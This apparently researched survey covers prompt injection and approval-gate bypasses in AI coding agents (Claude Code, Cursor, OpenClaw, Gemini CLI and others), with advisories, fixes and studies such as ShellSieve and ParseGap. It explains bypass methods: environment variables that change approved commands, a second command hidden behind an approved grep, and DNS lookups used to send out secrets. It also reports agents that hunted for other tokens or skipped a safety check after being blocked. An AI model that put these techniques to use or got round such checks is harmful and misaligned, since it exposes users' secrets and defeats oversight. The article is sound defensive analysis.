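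Guan explains the difficulty by noting that the injected text is "context that the agent is designed to process". An agent that didn't read the pull request would be safe from the injected text but couldn't do the review.

The same piece of text can also involve both faults. Escaping a branch name prevents Bash from executing it as code, but a model that later lists the project's branches still processes the name as natural language.

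### Taking tools away

A project can limit what a stranger's instruction achieves, even if nobody can reliably stop the model from following it. Guan advises treating the agent like an employee and applying the need-to-know principle. An agent that reviews code by reading it doesn't need Bash. Without a shell, the model could not have run a command in the attack on Claude Code Security Review.

A list of the few tools the job requires is shorter than a list of forbidden commands and doesn't depend on predicting the attack. Anthropic's fix removed one command from a reviewer that could still run many others, and a secret on the runner can usually be reached in more than one way.

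Even so, removing Bash does not protect secrets that the remaining tools can reach. Microsoft found this problem in Claude Code's GitHub action, which protected Bash but not the file-reading tool. Microsoft also saw an attempted attack that needed neither a shell nor a secret. It targeted an agent that resolved issues in a copy of a documentation project and could search the repository, read its files and open pull requests. An issue disguised as a feature request got the agent to propose a change containing hidden code, which would have attacked visitors to the documentation site if a maintainer had accepted the change. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy for practice. The agent needed all three tools to do its job, so a shorter list of tools would not have been practical.

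Tool restrictions are therefore most effective for agents with small tasks. A project can remove almost all of a summariser's tools, but an agent that builds and tests code has to run programs, so the project must protect its secrets some other way.

### Narrower tokens with shorter lives

A token that expires soon gives a thief less time to use it. GitHub's built-in workflow token stops working when the job ends, so someone who found it in a comment the next morning couldn't use it, but a program waiting for the comment might. The Codex token that Phantom Labs found was already short-lived, and SecurityWeek reports that the researchers managed to extract and use it before it expired. An injected command can also use a token on the runner itself, where the token is still valid because the job is running.

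Narrow permissions help however fast the attacker is. If a token can only add labels to issues in one repository, a thief can only mislabel those issues. Microsoft recommends giving each workflow its own key with the least access it needs, and monitoring at the provider for use from new addresses or sudden increases in traffic. Separate keys make it easier to tell which workflow leaked and to cancel its key without stopping the others. These precautions are especially important for model keys, because many remain valid until someone cancels them, and a thief can run up a large bill in the meantime.

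Permission to read needs as much care as permission to write. The Stack's *How one word allowed a security researcher to steal private data* reports that the company Noma Security got GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's own system for running agents, to share data from a private repository. The attacker only had to open an issue. In such a case the attacker doesn't need the token, because the agent uses it to fetch the data and then passes them on. Token expiry doesn't prevent this, but a token that covered only the public repository would have kept the agent from fetching private data.

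### Keeping secrets away from the job that reads the issue

Microsoft advises projects to follow the Agents Rule of Two, under which a workflow should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, have access to secrets or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. In Guan's demonstration, Claude Code Security Review did all three. It read a title written by a stranger, had access to the keys and posted a public comment.

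A project can follow the rule by splitting the work between two jobs. For example, an agent that sorts new bug reports could have a reading job and a labelling job. The reading job would receive the issue but no GitHub token, and it would have to return one of four labels. The labelling job would not receive the issue. It would check that the answer is one of the four labels and apply it, using a token that can do nothing else. A stranger who completely controlled the model in the reading job could then put the wrong label on an issue, which is tolerable. The split also makes validation useful again, because the text passed between the jobs has only four acceptable values.

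The reading job still has one secret, the key it uses to call the model, which was among the data leaked in the Claude and Gemini attacks. To keep the key from the agent, the project has to run the agent without it and have a separate process add it to each request. The job also needs restricted network access, because otherwise an injected command could send data out directly, bypassing the labels. The security company Sophos points out that sandboxing a job that still has its secrets and internet access is no substitute for these measures.

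Two separate jobs can still affect each other if they share a writable workspace. OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues ran an agent more than once, and Novee showed that the first run could leave instructions for the next in `AGENTS.md`, a file Codex reads for guidance about a project. The second agent then followed a stranger's text as if the project's owners had written it. OpenAI separated the stages and now documents the file as untrusted input, and Underhill advises against sharing a writable workspace between agents. *GitInject* describes a related problem in which the file arrives in the pull request and the agent loads it as trusted guidance.

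Splitting the jobs gives the strongest protection of these measures, because it works even when the model does everything the attacker wants. It suits labels and summaries best. A written review can still contain false statements, though it can't contain keys that the job never had. An agent that writes code is the hardest case, because a later job that builds or tests its code with secrets present gives the attacker a second chance. OpenAI advises companies not to let untrusted content authorise consequential actions by itself. For generated code, this means that a person reads the change before any job with a publishing token runs it.

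## Environment variables that change approved commands in Cursor and OpenClaw

Reviewing a command before it runs helps only if its text shows what it will do. The text is often incomplete because many programs also take instructions from environment variables. These variables can set the editor Git opens, the program Git uses for remote connections, the file a shell runs before anything else, and the compiler a build tool uses. Whoever sets such a variable can make a command run an extra program, or a different one, without changing the command line.

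Other variables control which settings file a program reads, which server it downloads software packages from, or whether it checks that server's identity. Developers use all of these for ordinary reasons, such as testing a project with a different compiler, so a harness can't simply refuse every variable.

*ASTELD* (2026), a classification framework for agents that uses OpenClaw as its case study, places one environment-variable flaw among OpenClaw's approval bypasses. In all of these bypasses, what the user sees at approval differs from what the machine then executes.

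### Built-in commands that Cursor trusted

*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, January 2026) describes a flaw that researchers at Pillar Security found in Cursor's agent, now listed as CVE-2026-22708. Cursor had two checks on the commands its agent ran: the user's allowlist and a service on Cursor's servers that judged whether each command was an executable program.

The shell built-in `export` marks a variable so that later programs inherit it. Cursor's service classed built-ins such as `export` and `set` as safe, so they ran without a prompt even when the allowlist was empty. A user who leaves the list empty presumably expects to be asked to approve every command.

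An injected instruction in a web page or document could therefore get the agent to change variables without the user seeing it. The user would see only a later command, such as one that lists Git branches, and reading it carefully wouldn't help because its text would be accurate. If the user had already put that command on the allowlist, as many developers do with `git` and `python`, no prompt would appear. Lisichkin concludes that allowlists made the problem worse because they automatically approved the commands that triggered the attack.

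Some of the built-ins could also do harm without a second command. Combined with certain shell syntax, they could write to a file or run code immediately, and Cursor's check didn't detect this because of a parsing error.

The security company Elttam published research in 2020 on using environment variables to run code. At the time, an attacker needed access to the victim's machine to set the variables, and someone with that access usually had easier options. An agent that follows instructions in a web page lets an attacker set the variables remotely.

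### Cursor's response

Pillar reported the flaw on 11 August 2025. According to Lisichkin, Cursor called it a "systemic issue" in September and had two major initiatives under way. Cursor fixed it in January 2026. MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), the official record of the flaw, lists 2.3 as the fixed version and describes the flaw as affecting Cursor only when it runs commands automatically with an allowlist.

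Cursor now asks the user about any command that its server-side parser can't classify. This is a sound change because an unfamiliar command no longer runs unnoticed, even if the question is unnecessary. But an allowlisted command still isn't safe in every environment, because it will run with the changed value of any environment variable that was altered in some other way.

Lisichkin wants developers to abandon allowlists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment. Cursor has moved some way towards this. In November 2025 the security company HiddenLayer published another way to bypass the allowlist, along with a reply in which Cursor recommended the sandbox on macOS and promised versions for Linux and Windows. Cursor now describes its auto-run settings as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, one of these settings,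 Auto-review, runs allowlisted calls immediately. Other shell commands run in the sandbox when possible, and a second model reviews calls that can't be sandboxed. Users have a good reason to keep the allowlist short, since the calls on it skip both the sandbox and the review.

A sandbox prevents a Git command with an altered environment from reading files outside it, but the command can still damage the project it is working on and may have login credentials for the server where the project is stored.

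### Requests that carry their own variables

OpenClaw's agent didn't need a built-in command to change a variable. According to OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, a request to run a command has a separate field for environment variables, which the harness adds to those the command would inherit anyway. A gate that checks only the command never looks at this field. The maintainers dealt with it by keeping a list of forbidden variables, which the harness removed from each request, and the list turned out to be incomplete again and again. From February to May 2026, at least eleven releases corrected how OpenClaw handled such variables. (OpenClaw numbers its versions roughly by date.)

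Version 2026.2.21 blocked the variables that name a shell's startup file. GitLab scores that flaw 7.8 out of 10. The same release stopped skills, the add-on packages that extend an agent, from setting dangerous variables, including one that controls the JavaScript runtime Node.js, as OSV's *GHSA-82g8-464f-2mv7* (2026) records. (GHSA numbers are GitHub's identifiers for security advisories.)

OSV's *GHSA-2fgq-7j6h-9rm4* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-32003, explains that OpenClaw had blocked startup-file variables but not those that configure shell tracing, a debugging feature that prints each command as Bash runs it. Bash expands part of the tracing settings, so a caller could put a command substitution in a variable that holds them and run extra commands before an allowlisted one.

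Version 2026.2.22 added the tracing variables to the forbidden list. It also introduced a list of permitted variables for commands that start a shell and give it text to run. For these commands, a request could set only the terminal type, language and use of colour, and the harness dropped any other variables. This blocked the startup-file and tracing variables, and would also have blocked any other shell variables that nobody had thought to forbid.

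The list of permitted environment variables applied only to shells. A test in OpenClaw's *fix(security): block shell env allowlist bypass in system.run* confirms that other programs kept their ordinary overrides, so Git, package managers and compilers still depended on the list of forbidden variables.

### From helper programs to compilers

In March, OSV's *GHSA-j425-whc4-4jgc* (2026) reported that OpenClaw had also failed to block variables that choose helper programs and settings for Git, text editors and npm, the package manager for JavaScript. The underlying fault, it explains, was that OpenClaw tied approval to the program and its arguments, while the process it started could also inherit variables from the request. Version 2026.3.7 blocked more variable names, along with all names that start with certain prefixes. Blocking a prefix is better than blocking a single name because it also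 covers variables that Git's or npm's developers add later, but it only helps with prefixes the maintainers know about.

Two weeks later, version 2026.3.22 blocked variables that could make a package manager download software from an attacker's server when the user had approved a normal installation. GitHub's *OpenClaw's incomplete host env sanitization blocklist allows supply-chain redirection* (2026) rates this flaw critical. The release also fixed a flaw described in OSV's *GHSA-39pp-xp36-q6mg* (2026). OpenClaw had applied its blocklist inconsistently, so a blocked variable in a request could still get through.

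Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32076* (2026) describes two more variables that version 2026.3.28 blocked. One pointed Git to a directory of template files and the other pointed Amazon's command-line tool to a settings file, so an approved command could run untrusted code or load credentials chosen by an attacker. Version 2026.3.31, released three days later, blocked variables that replace the compiler during a build, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41373*. It also blocked variables that control proxies, encrypted connections and the container program Docker, according to OSV's *GHSA-9gp8-hjxr-6f34* (2026).

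In April, GitLab's *GHSA-cm8v-2vh9-cxf3* (2026) reported more Git variables, which could redirect Git's operations, and described the flaw as a variant of the one in March. On the same day, GitLab's *GHSA-7437-7hg8-frrw* (2026) reported variables for several build tools that could lead to code execution. Version 2026.4.8 fixed both flaws. Two versions later, the maintainers blocked startup variables for text editors and the Lua programming language, which are listed in OSV's *CVE-2026-43584* (2026).

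Developers choose the variables for their own programs, and no register of them exists. To write a complete list, the maintainers would have had to know the documentation of every tool a user might install, including tools released after they wrote it, so the omissions don't look like carelessness. Lists of forbidden commands have a similar weakness.

### When the list is right but the check misses it

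CVE-2026-42435 poses a bigger problem for the idea of a permitted list. A command line can also assign variables in its own text, before the program name. According to GCVE's *GHSA-J6C7-3H5X-99G9* (2026), OpenClaw missed some forms of these assignments, which could affect the same tracing variables as in February. By then, the maintainers had forbidden those variables by name and left them off the permitted list for shells. The flaw affects versions from 2026.2.22, which introduced the permitted list, up to but not including 2026.4.12, which recognises more ways of starting a shell and blocks assignments among a command's arguments.

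So a short list works only if the harness applies it at the right times and checks every place where a variable can enter. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53864* (2026) describes two Node.js variables that could enter through a skill, a tool's settings or a `.env` file, where a project keeps its own variables. The maintainers had blocked a different Node.js variable for skills in February, and they blocked these two in May, in version 2026.5.26.

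A list of permitted variables is still a better default than a list of forbidden ones, mainly because its mistakes are easier to notice. If the maintainers leave a harmless variable off the permitted list, somebody's build fails and that person complains, whereas a dangerous variable missing from a forbidden list causes no visible problem until a researcher or an attacker notices. A permitted list is inconvenient for developers who choose compilers or build options through variables, but the harness could prompt them to approve each variable outside the list and show its value.

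OpenClaw has since made the environment part of some approvals. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an approval for a command on a paired machine covers the working directory, the exact arguments and any variables in the request. This keeps a caller from getting approval for one environment and running the command in another, provided that approval and execution read variable names the same way. OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* describes a case, fixed in version 2026.4.2, in which the two steps read names differently, so some variables reached the command without being part of the approval. The approver also has to know what each variable does, which is difficult for a build tool's internal settings.

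Neither measure removes secrets from a command. The February list limited only the variables that a request could add, so it did not protect against a leak like the one GoPlus reported in March.

### Whom OpenClaw trusts

The maintainers rated several of these flaws medium severity. According to OSV, they gave CVE-2026-32003 that rating because an attacker must already be able to ask OpenClaw to run commands and to supply variables with them. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats everyone who has logged in to the gateway, the central process that receives requests, as a trusted operator. It describes approvals as "guardrails for operator intent", meant to catch an operator's mistakes, not to separate hostile users from each other. It also excludes reports of prompt injection unless the attack gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox.

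This view has considerable merit. A trusted operator who wants to do damage rarely needs an obscure Git variable. OpenClaw also runs commands on the user's machine without asking by default, so an unchanged installation had no approval to bypass. The flaws affected more careful users, who had turned on an allowlist or approvals.

The assumption fails when the person who logged in is not the source of the request. If the model reads a hostile web page and then fills in the variables field, OpenClaw receives an authenticated request whose contents came from the page. In their trust model, OpenClaw's maintainers advise users to assume that someone can manipulate the model. OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q*, on a related allowlist flaw, lists injected content as one way an attacker could influence a command. In OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), on changes that an agent makes to OpenClaw's configuration,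 the maintainers kept the severity high because the model "is not a trusted principal". They also replaced the list of forbidden changes with a list of permitted ones, so that all others are rejected. A changed setting lasts longer than a compiler variable, but it is still hard to see why the model should be untrusted when it edits settings and covered by its operator's trust when it sets the variable.

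Trusting the operator also gives little reason to trust a `.env` file in a downloaded project or a skill from a stranger. *ASTELD* counts 1,184 malicious skills in ClawHavoc, an attack on OpenClaw's marketplace. OpenClaw has since restricted what a project's `.env` file may set. Ordinary project variables still work, but credentials, redirected addresses and OpenClaw's own controls must come from a source the user manages. A shared agent is another weak point because everyone who can message it can use its tools. The trust model therefore rules out sharing one among people who don't trust each other.

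The scores for CVE-2026-42435 vary widely, partly because raters made different assumptions about the attacker. GCVE's copy of the maintainers' advisory rates it moderate. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42435* (2026) gives it a low score of 3.7, while OSV's *CVE-2026-42435* (2026) carries a high score of 8.7 from the security company VulnCheck. If a company installs urgent updates only for high scores, whether it updated at once would have depended on which database its scanner used. The lower scores suit an agent that takes instructions only from its owner and reads only the owner's files. The higher scores are the safer guide for an agent that reads email, web pages or public bug reports.

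## Lists of allowed and forbidden commands in Gemini CLI and Claude Code

Lists of allowed and forbidden commands are as hard to complete as OpenClaw's list of forbidden variables, and they also depend on the harness correctly identifying the commands in a line. Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code both had faults of this kind in 2025, which have since been fixed.

### An approved search in Gemini CLI

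Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025. Two days later, the security company Tracebit reported that the agent could run any command unnoticed if the user opened it in a folder containing hostile text. The user only had to ask about the project and approve one harmless command.

Gemini CLI asked for permission before running a shell command, and the user could approve the same command for the rest of the session. In Tracebit's demonstration, instructions hidden in a long licence text got the agent to propose a search with `grep`, a standard search program. Many people would approve `grep` for the whole session, because a first search often fails. The agent then issued a line that began with `grep` but also contained a second command, which sent the user's environment variables to a server. Gemini CLI ran the entire line because it extracted what it took to be the main program's name, `grep`,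 and matched that against the approved commands.

The interface displayed the commands that the agent ran, but Tracebit found a way to hide the second command, so a user watching would have seen an ordinary search.

Google raised the report's priority and severity on 23 July and released a fix, version 0.1.14, two days later. By then, several other people had independently found the command-matching fault. The fixed version shows the full command and asks the user about any additional programs in it. Google told Tracebit that Gemini CLI's security model centres on sandboxing, and that a red warning stays on the screen whenever the sandbox is off. However, the sandbox was off by default, so users who kept the default settings always saw the warning and had no reason to connect it with one `grep` command.

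### Commands that Claude Code considered harmless

Tracebit also examined Codex and Claude Code and found that neither appeared vulnerable, partly because both parsed commands more carefully. Claude Code's problems that year came from the commands it ran by default without asking the user.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a post on a security blog, describes a flaw in Claude Code's built-in allowlist, the list of commands that run without a prompt. The author noticed that some commands never caused a prompt, found the list in the program's code, and asked Claude which entries an attacker could misuse. Claude picked out four network tools, including `ping`. These programs look up a server by its name, and the lookup sends the name to a machine that the name's owner can control, so a key written into the name leaves the developer's computer. Claude Code recognised the programs correctly but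 let them run without a prompt, even though each could send data out.

The author reported this on 26 May 2025 and suggested removing the four tools from the list, so that the user would have to approve them. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4 and reported the fix on 6 June. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-55284, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates its severity 7.1 out of 10.

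The second case, CVE-2025-66032, concerned programs that normally only read data. RyotaK (2026) explains in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* that Claude Code ran `echo`, `sort`, `sed` and several others without asking for permission. Some of these can also write files or start other programs when given certain arguments, so Anthropic had attached a pattern of forbidden arguments to each one.

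RyotaK found eight ways past the patterns. Three used options that Anthropic had not forbidden but that were as powerful as the forbidden ones. One used a shortened option name, which Git accepts but the pattern did not recognise. Another used `sed`, which can run a shell command from within its editing instructions, without any special option. In two others, Claude Code interpreted an argument differently from the program it started. The last used a form of variable expansion that Bash performs but Claude Code did not detect.

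The official description, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), attributes the flaw to errors in parsing shell commands, which fits only some of the eight bypasses. Even a perfect parser would have allowed a dangerous option that was missing from the blocklist. According to RyotaK, Anthropic fixed all eight in version 1.0.93 by replacing the blocklist with an allowlist, so that an overlooked option leads only to an unnecessary permission prompt.

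### What it means to block an operation

Users also write their own lists of forbidden commands, and many store them in a project's repository. Chen and Lin collected such lists from GitHub in 2026 and tested whether the lists blocked what the users apparently wanted to block.

One open-source project had a denylist to protect its `.env` file, where projects often keep keys. Six rules blocked six common programs for displaying or searching text if the command mentioned a file with `.env` in its name. The list omitted a program for copying files, which can copy one to the screen, and a program for comparing files, which can print everything that one file contains and another doesn't. The agent could still use either to print the keys.

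Chen and Lin define an operation by the change it makes to some part of the machine, such as the file system, so two programs that produce the same change perform the same operation. A denylist *fully* blocks an operation if it rejects every command available on the machine that performs it, and *incompletely* blocks it if it rejects some of those commands but not all. Chen and Lin use the term "bypass" for any command that performs the operation and that the list doesn't reject.

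This definition applies only to operations that a list covers. The project with the `.env` rules had no rule about reading its README file, so the agent reading that file doesn't count as a failure.

### How ShellSieve finds bypasses

Chen and Lin built ShellSieve, a program that searches for bypasses automatically. It covers reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying files, and changing their permissions or owner. They ran the tests on a standard installation of Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

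For each command on the machine, ShellSieve gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 the help text, the manual page and any entry in GTFOBins, a public catalogue of standard programs that attackers misuse. The model proposes arguments that might make the command perform one of the seven operations without help from any other command. To establish which operations each denylist blocks, ShellSieve does the same for the commands in the list, but accepts only proposals that the list would refuse.

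The model's proposals can be wrong, so ShellSieve runs each one in a sandbox. To test whether a command can read a file, it puts a unique marker in a new file and checks whether the marker appears in the command's output. To test deletion, it checks whether the file is gone. It ignores warnings and error codes, because a command can print a secret and still return an error. If a proposal fails, the model receives the error message and can try again up to five times. ShellSieve then looks for bypasses, which are commands that a list doesn't cover but that can perform an operation the list blocks.

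The method is strong because it runs the proposals. Having a second model judge them would have been simpler, but that model might have shared the first one's mistakes about what a command does. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, so an attacker could easily afford a similar search.

### Results from 1,709 lists

The collection contained 1,709 denylists with 13,332 rules. Of these lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for the open-source agent OpenCode, and 136 for Codex. (The paper's introduction gives 1,731 lists in one place, but the abstract and conclusion give 1,709, which matches the breakdown by agent.) For each of the seven operations, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that blocked it did so incompletely.

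Popular projects, those with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, had the lowest rate of incomplete blocking for four of the seven operations. But only 11 projects had that many stars, while 1,629 had fewer than 100, so the results mainly describe small projects.

Repairing a list by adding commands would be tedious. To close the gaps in every operation it blocked, a list needed 180 more commands on average and 603 in the worst case. Lists that blocked reading needed 217 more on average to block it fully, and lists that blocked deletion needed 54. The overall average is below 217 presumably because many lists don't try to block reading at all. The list's author would also have to repeat the work whenever someone installed new software.

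Chen and Lin found that, for most operations, less popular commands were more likely to be bypasses, which suggests that people who write these lists often miss commands because they don't know about them. They would find many of these commands by searching the documentation. Among commands whose short public help page mentions an operation, 40.1% were bypasses for it, compared with 5.7% of those whose page doesn't.

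Chen and Lin also propose that people who write the lists deliberately leave out versatile commands because their agents need them for other work. Commands that could perform several operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. This is weak evidence of intent, since a command that can do more has more chances to get past a list, whatever the writer was thinking. But versatile commands are difficult to forbid in practice, because a project could hardly forbid all file copying just to protect one file.

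### How much the results prove

ShellSieve tested only file operations. Chen and Lin left out network access because testing it would have required simulated servers, so the results don't show how well lists stop an agent from sending data out. The bypass figures are too low because the model can't find every possible bypass, though each one it found worked in the sandbox.

The larger uncertainty is what the people who wrote the lists wanted, because Chen and Lin didn't interview them. Chen and Lin assumed that someone who forbids one command for deleting files wants to prevent deletion, but that person may only have wanted to stop the most common way of wiping a folder by accident. They count such a list as fragile even if it does what its writer intended.

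A short denylist catches an agent's first careless command, but an agent that keeps trying may well find another command that the list doesn't block. Agents sometimes look for another way without any attacker's help. Anthropic has published examples from its internal incident log. In one, an agent met a login error and began searching environment variables and settings files for other tokens. In another, a deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

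Protecting a `.env` file directly makes more sense than forbidding programs that could read it. Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 warned that denylist patterns for Bash "can be bypassed" and showed a rule that prevents Claude Code's file-reading tool from opening `.env`. A University of Vermont guide says that Claude Code's sandbox covers Bash and the programs it starts, but not the built-in reading tool. A project that relies on these two controls therefore needs the rule for the reading tool and the sandbox for Bash.

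A command that the denylist misses still normally needs the user's approval unless an allowlist covers it, so the damage depends on how carefully the user reviews approval requests.

### Why asking the user is a weak fallback

The 93% approval rate that Chen and Lin cite comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published on 25 March. Anthropic argues that frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a higher figure of 97%.

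Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate alone, because most commands that an agent proposes are harmless and deserve approval. Fatigue may not explain the whole difference, however, since a plan is easier to judge than a shell command and gives users more grounds for disagreement.

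Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that measured attention directly. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers who believed they were joining a coding study. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

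The testers had no files of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers on their own machines may be more careful. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline during a session, because it was equally artificial at the start. The decline also suggests that adding prompts can make each one less useful, because users who are asked about many harmless commands get into the habit of approving them.

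Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for Bash. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can start any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

### A second model as the approver

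Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, to decide whether to allow an action. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the harness applies deny rules and explicit ask rules before it runs the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that narrow allow rules also still apply and that the agent can edit files inside the project without review. The classifier evaluates most other actions, including shell commands that no rule has settled.

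Auto mode suspends allow rules such as those for Python or for every shell command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. It identifies these rules with another list, of programs that can run arbitrary code. Anthropic had already written that "any list will inevitably be incomplete" when Chen and Lin found that this list was also incomplete and reported the gap to the company.

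The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive files, web pages or command output, which is where injected instructions usually arrive. If a web page contains an instruction to send the project's keys to some address, the classifier can still detect that the user didn't ask for this. A separate check scans the incoming material and warns the agent about suspicious text.

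Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action by what it would do, regardless of how the command is written. The classifier considers the contents of any script that the agent writes and then runs, and it treats a chain of commands as one action. This addresses the weakness that Gemini CLI's allowlist had, although a model interprets commands less predictably than a parser does.

Auto mode checks each action in up to two stages. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, tuned to block when in doubt, which clears most actions. If this first check blocks an action, the model evaluates the same material again with step-by-step reasoning. If auto mode still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness asks the user to decide.

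### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the launch in March:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

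The second stage removes most of the needless interruptions, but it roughly triples the share of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic evidently considered this tradeoff worthwhile, since users who are interrupted too often turn the checks off.

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused one or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the branch's history.

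Going by Anthropic's descriptions, none of the three sets was meant to test for accidents like the one with OpenClaw, where the harmful part of the command looked like formatting.

Later tests gave better results. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Apollo Research, a British company that evaluates AI systems, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The second test included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement was not confined to the examples it had studied.

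Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. This is reassuring about the product but is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average when recent Claude models ran with permission checks off. Codex's equivalent, automatic review, had a clearer effect. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review.

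Anthropic sells the product and designed or commissioned all these tests, but it doesn't present auto mode as better than every human reviewer. In its March post, it calls the 17% miss rate "arguably a regression" for someone who checks each action carefully, though the rate is a large improvement for someone who had turned the checks off.

### Auto mode as the default

Auto mode began as an optional research preview on Anthropic's Team plan. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual paid plans and the Team plan. According to Anthropic's current documentation, from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, unless a setting or an administrator changes this. Claude Sonnet 5 has replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the usual classifier.

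Since version 2.1.302, unattended runs that a script starts begin in manual mode unless the developer chooses another. In these runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or program has been set up to approve it. Auto mode also denies an action when Anthropic's server should have reviewed it but returns no verdict.

Anthropic has also made some refusals stricter. The classifier is now meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Before the agent pushes code or opens a pull request, the classifier receives information about whether the destination is public, because an action that is routine in a private repository can leak information in a public one.

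The documentation still warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. On 26 August, less than two weeks after the default changed, Embrace The Red demonstrated a prompt injection that got past auto mode, according to Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?*. The user had asked only for a summary of a website, and the injection ran code on their machine.

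## Tests of what agents approve against what the shell runs

Researchers found most of the flaws in Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw one at a time, by reading the code or trying out commands. *ParseGap*, a November 2026 paper by Jieyu Li of Fudan University, reports a systematic search for such flaws. Li gave thousands of commands to the approval gates of eight coding agents, ran the same commands in Bash, and compared what each gate allowed with what each command did. The agents were Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Cline, Roo Code and Continue. All eight gates let through effects that the policy forbade. As a remedy, Li proposes ShellPlan, a gate that runs only the command it has checked.

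### Checking and running the same command

Li's main policy is read-only, so the agent may inspect a project but not change it. The policy allows 18 programs that read or search, six Git commands that only display information, and restricted use of two more programs. Making a lasting change to any file or starting an unlisted program violates the policy.

The test software gives each command to the vendor's unmodified checker, with the policy written as faithfully as the vendor's rule format allows. It also runs the command in Bash, inside a container with no network access and the same starting files each time. It records every program that starts and compares the files before and after the run. *ParseGap* defines a violation as a command that the checker allows but that has at least one forbidden effect when Bash runs it.

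Commands with no forbidden effect don't count, however suspicious they look, because a checker could otherwise improve its score by refusing commands that would never have worked. Excluding them left 4,174 commands in six sets. One set repeats 33 examples from published advisories, and others combine features of Bash's grammar or use standard programs in ways their manuals describe. ShellSieve tested lists that users had written, while Li tested the vendors' code.

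*ParseGap* distinguishes three ways in which approval and execution can diverge:

- In a *parse divergence*, the checker and Bash split the text into different commands or words, and the checker allows the command because of that difference.
- In a *utility divergence*, they split the text the same way, but an approved program writes a file or starts another program because of its arguments, a variable set on the same line, or a redirection of its output.
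- In a *confinement divergence*, approval changes the sandbox, and the command does something that the sandbox the user chose would have prevented.

A violation can belong to more than one of these categories. Li traced the violations to 17 root causes and classes 15 of them as defects. The other two are defaults that let some agents run commands without asking for approval when no user is present.

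### Commands that the checker doesn't see

Seven of the root causes are faults in how a checker reads the command text. The one with the widest reach is in tree-sitter-bash, an open-source parser that Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI use. For some inputs, it reports one harmless command where Bash runs two. Even if the user has a deny rule for the second command, the rule has no effect because the parser's output doesn't include that command.

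Gemini CLI's newer parser is still a large improvement on the name matching it used in 2025. In *ParseGap*, Gemini CLI allowed 4.2% of 968 adversarial commands, while Roo Code, Cline and Qwen Code each allowed more than 40%. But a fault in a parser affects every agent that uses it. The parser's maintainers can fix this one for all of them, but each vendor then has to ship the fixed version.

Qwen Code did badly for a different reason. Its checker flagged certain risky commands for the user's approval, but a later step let one of the user's allow rules override that. Li attributes the high rate to this fault in the order of the rules, which a better parser wouldn't fix.

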